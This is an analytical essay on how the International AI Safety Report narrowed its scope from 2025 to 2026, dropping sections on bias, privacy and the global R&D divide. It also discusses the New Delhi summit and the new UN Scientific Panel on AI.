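Both entries on the interim report's page of differing views are from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, Ireland's nominee to the Panel. In the first, he objects that the tone is excessively negative and could give policymakers the impression that the outlook is bleak whatever they do. In the second, as Bengio records it, he asks for later editions to assess AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to include regulatory remedies. He also wants them to cover human rights assessments, which people can carry out before developing or deploying an AI system, and calls the lack of this coverage "a significant omission".

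Neither entry on the page concerns the balance between present-day harms and speculative risks, or argues that loss of control received too much or too little attention. The lack of such objections is weak evidence of agreement, because only Panel members could use the page. The interim report states in its section on loss of control that some experts consider such scenarios implausible and others consider them likely, but it does not say which contributors held which view.

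Seoighe's complaint about human rights was fair. The interim report does not use human rights law as a standard in its sections on bias, fairness and privacy, although it notes that legal definitions of fairness may rest on constitutions and case law. The 2025 report cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for the right to work, in the section on jobs, and for protection against attacks on a person's honour and reputation, in the section on fake content. Its section on bias mentions only in passing that policymakers must judge whether AI is safe enough to use "without threatening human or other rights".

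The Declaration protects privacy in the same sentence as honour and reputation, but the 2025 writers do not cite it in the section on privacy. They mostly discuss how models leak data and how developers could prevent it. Citing the Declaration would have raised the question, which Marda also raises in her work, of whether a government's interference with someone's privacy is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Human rights law requires the government to show that it is.

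## The 2026 report: a narrower scope

The 2026 report concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They acknowledge in a footnote that the 2025 report had a broader scope, including "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". Of these, bias and privacy are closest to Marda's research.

The word "emerging" is a little misleading, because some of these risks are already causing harm. The 2026 report still covers scams, sexual images made without the subject's consent, and signs of growing loneliness among some users of AI companion apps. So Bengio and colleagues dropped only certain kinds of present-day harm.

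### What they cut

The 2025 report had six sections on systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI. They covered labour markets, the global AI R&D divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. Of these, the 2026 report keeps only the section on labour markets. It also drops the section on bias, which the 2025 report classed as a malfunction. Its one new section on systemic risks, about human autonomy, covers evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and that people tend to trust its answers without checking them.

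The footnote does not mention the R&D divide or market concentration. The words "such as" allow for topics it does not list, but someone who read only the footnote would not learn that the main section on global inequality had been removed.

The sections cut from the 2025 report, on bias, privacy, the environment and the R&D divide, had taken up about 28 pages, while the entire risks chapter of the 2026 report has about 52. The sections on the most severe risks (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control) also shrank, from about 26 pages in total to 22.

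### Bengio's reasons

In his foreword, Bengio writes that the team narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation". There seems to be no public record of whom they consulted or what people told them, so it is unclear whether human rights groups or senior advisers such as Marda had a say.

One of his reasons is uncertainty. Policymakers who act early on a poorly understood risk may adopt measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues argue that this dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is thinnest, so a careful review is most useful there. That is sensible, but it does not quite match what they cut, since in the 2025 report Bengio described much of the evidence on bias and on remedies for the R&D divide as thin. It is also not obvious that labour markets are more of a frontier problem than bias, because even the most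 capable models work worse in some languages than in others.

His other reason is to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This probably better explains why the report dropped these particular subjects, but the UN panel barely existed at the time. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and its 40 members began their terms on 12 February 2026, after the 2026 report had come out, according to Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. For the first few months, the panel to which Bengio had left these subjects had not published anything.

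Bengio and colleagues also appeal to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the 2023 summit and which emphasised risks from frontier AI. But as they acknowledge, the declaration also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so it could support either a narrow or a broad scope.

### What remains on inequality

Global inequality now appears mainly as facts scattered through other sections. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by late 2025. In some countries over half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10 per cent. Bengio and colleagues list this among the main developments of the year and warn that risks may take different forms in different countries.

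Adoption only partly indicates who is at risk, though. Someone in Delhi who has never used a chatbot can still be harmed if the police or a welfare office uses one to assess her.

The 2026 report also still covers the costs behind the R&D divide. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model at about $500 million, and cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. However, they discuss these costs as something that could slow AI progress, not as a barrier to poorer countries. They are more encouraging about distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. It lets developers with less money build capable systems, although they still depend on someone else's stronger model.

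The 2026 report also has less on the people who label training data. In describing how companies build models, Bengio and colleagues mention data labelling as an input whose cost could change with wages, platform policies or rules on cross-border contracts. The 2025 report's section on the divide had also covered the workers' conditions.

The sections on labour markets and societal resilience could have covered some of this material, but their summaries do not distinguish between rich and poor countries. Bengio and colleagues report no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. They use "societal resilience" to mean a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm caused by AI. They recommend no particular policy, but their examples of resilience measures include stronger critical infrastructure,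 tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. The countries with the least AI industry will presumably find these measures hardest to afford.

The most direct statement on inequality is in a foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology. He writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that "fair access to compute and data" is essential ("compute" means processing power). This is a government's position, which the report's writers did not have to test against evidence.

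Vaishnaw also lists concentration of power among the challenges the report reviews, although no section covers it. Bengio's team had just dropped its section on market concentration when he complained, in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch, that the media and the public pay too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies or entrench politicians.

### One chatbot in both editions

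To illustrate the change, suppose a clinic in Ethiopia uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions in Amharic, and its answers are much worse than in English.

The 2025 report would mainly classify this as bias. Computer Weekly quoted its warning that bias can lead to the "systematic neglect of certain groups or viewpoints". The chatbot would also fit the report's section on the R&D divide if local developers had adapted a foreign model.

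The 2026 report covers the same failure under current capabilities, in a passage on uneven performance across languages and cultures. If the chatbot gave a patient false information, the section on reliability would also apply. The evidence is more specific than in the 2025 section on bias, which gave no effect sizes. Bengio and colleagues cite an evaluation of 83 languages in which models did substantially worse in languages that have little digital text or do not use the Latin alphabet. In another study, models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. Models also seem to reason better in languages with plenty of data, so progress in reasoning may widen the gap. Most of the tests that developers use to find such problems are heavily skewed towards English.

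Describing the problem as a gap in capability leaves out whether anyone has treated the patients unfairly. Engineers may close such a gap in the next model. If the clinic's managers thought of the problem as bias, they might also ask who chose the training data, who should compensate a patient after bad advice, and whether to use the chatbot at all. The 2025 report called for a "holistic and participatory approach" to bias, involving people with a range of perspectives. The 2026 report has no section where that advice would naturally belong.

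The new heading has some merit. A company may respond faster to a low test score than to an accusation of discrimination, and a policymaker who would skip a section on bias may still read one about what AI can do.

### The summit in New Delhi

While Bengio and colleagues were narrowing the report towards frontier AI, the summits they wrote it for were broadening their scope. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's, which 92 countries endorsed. India, the first host from the Global South, wanted governments to discuss how AI could improve healthcare, farming and education.

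Thirteen AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed voluntary commitments in New Delhi. One was to strengthen testing of their systems in underrepresented languages and cultures, which might help the Ethiopian clinic. A month earlier, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) had asked in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* whether the summit's interest in linguistic diversity would support local alternatives or just bring the dominant companies' products to more people. The testing commitment is closer to the second outcome.

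The report had its own session at the summit on 20 February. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), senior adviser Lee Tiedrich chaired the discussion and asked another senior adviser, Alondra Nelson, whether the report was right to look beyond catastrophic risks. Nelson said she had stayed involved because "it is attentive to a broader set of risks". She argued that job losses, manipulation and loss of autonomy can together threaten democracy, and that a misdiagnosis by a medical AI system is in some ways as important as a biological risk.

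Nelson defended the report for its breadth just after it had lost its sections on bias and privacy. The 2026 report is broader than a report on catastrophes alone would be, but narrower than the 2025 report.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, wanted her South-East Asian counterparts to start with "near and present dangers" because they might otherwise lose interest. Her examples were harmful AI-generated images and cyberattacks. The 2026 report covers both, so her case for attending to present-day harms, though good, is only a weak argument against the new scope.

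### Whether a safety report should be broad

The fullest public case for a narrow report is *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which drew on an expert workshop in July 2024. It proposed a yearly, scientist-led report on the risks of advanced AI alongside a broader UN report. Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, who co-wrote it, later joined the writing group for the 2026 report, but there is no evidence that the workshop was part of the consultation Bengio mentions.

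Pouget and colleagues argue that no single body can be fast, rigorous, comprehensive and politically legitimate at once. A broad report takes longer to write and gives governments more to argue about, and advanced AI changes so quickly that a slow report is soon out of date. But they concede that a narrow report leaves out technologies that already affect many people, such as facial recognition, and could frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about its most extreme risks.

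They also thought a broad report might worry the United States and the UK, which could see it as diluting the discussion of risk. But narrowing the scope did not keep the United States involved. It had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel in July 2025 but is not on the 2026 report's list of participating countries. It also opposed the broader alternative, a UN panel. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

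The critics who come closest to the opposite view were writing about AI policy in general or the summits, not the 2026 report. Deshmukh and colleagues complain that the summits' formal commitments address a narrow range of future risks and contain much less on labour, competition and children's safety. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, attack a style of reasoning in which even a tiny chance of human extinction, multiplied by countless future generations, outweighs any harm to people alive today, so that human rights can never come first.

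This objection does not apply directly to Bengio's reasons, which do not rest on such a calculation. In a more relevant argument, Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations can weaken democracies, which may then fail to cooperate against the gravest dangers. If so, writers who leave rights to another body may also misjudge the severe risks. They admit that part of this case still needs empirical research.

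The central disagreement is over whether frontier risks draw attention away from existing harms, and the evidence is mixed. Deshmukh and colleagues themselves observe that the Bletchley summit's focus on future dangers provoked a heated debate about existing harms. By 2026, governments were plainly paying attention to more than frontier risks. But the inclusion they promoted in New Delhi mostly meant giving more people access to AI. It did much less for people who need protection from others' use of it, such as the Delhi residents in Marda's research.

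A narrow report therefore seems defensible if another body covers the remaining subjects in comparable depth, which makes the UN panel's work important.

### The UN panel's first publications

The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026. Its seven subject areas include economic effects, the environment, and "human rights, information & democracy". The panel's mandate, as Minkara describes it, does not limit it to general-purpose AI, so in principle it could also assess predictive policing and emotion recognition.

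The UN panel's first publication was short, however. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment* gives its length as 59 pages, an average of about eight for each subject area. The 2025 report gave roughly as many pages to bias alone. According to Media Rights Agenda, the panel warned that countries will not share AI's benefits fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and cooperation.

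In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the UN panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. He approves of one passage, which attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, but thinks much of the rest undermines it. If he is right, the UN panel may be no better than the 2026 report at explaining who is responsible for a biased system.

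The two bodies are also less separate than Pouget and colleagues had recommended. They wanted the UN to involve governments closely and report every few years, while independent scientists wrote the faster, narrower report. The UN instead chose independent experts who report every year. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) names Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as the panel's co-chairs. Bengio is well placed to prevent duplication, but one person now has a large influence over both assessments. In September 2026, the UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control, a subject the 2026 report already covers.

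The UN panel plans to have its next annual report ready for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. That report should be a better test of whether the panel will examine bias and privacy in as much depth as the 2025 report did.

### Updates since February 2026

Both Key Updates came out within ten months of the 2025 report. Ten months after the 2026 report, the writers do not seem to have published any update or announced a third edition. Bengio told the New Delhi session that he was committed to supporting further reporting, and the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, would be a natural occasion for a new edition.

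He also suggested changing the format so that scientists would set out reasonable policy options and their likely consequences, including those of doing nothing, without recommending any of them. The options could include not using AI for a particular purpose, which Marda has pressed for in policing.

The contributor list of the 2026 report, which names Marda as a senior adviser, is still the most recent.
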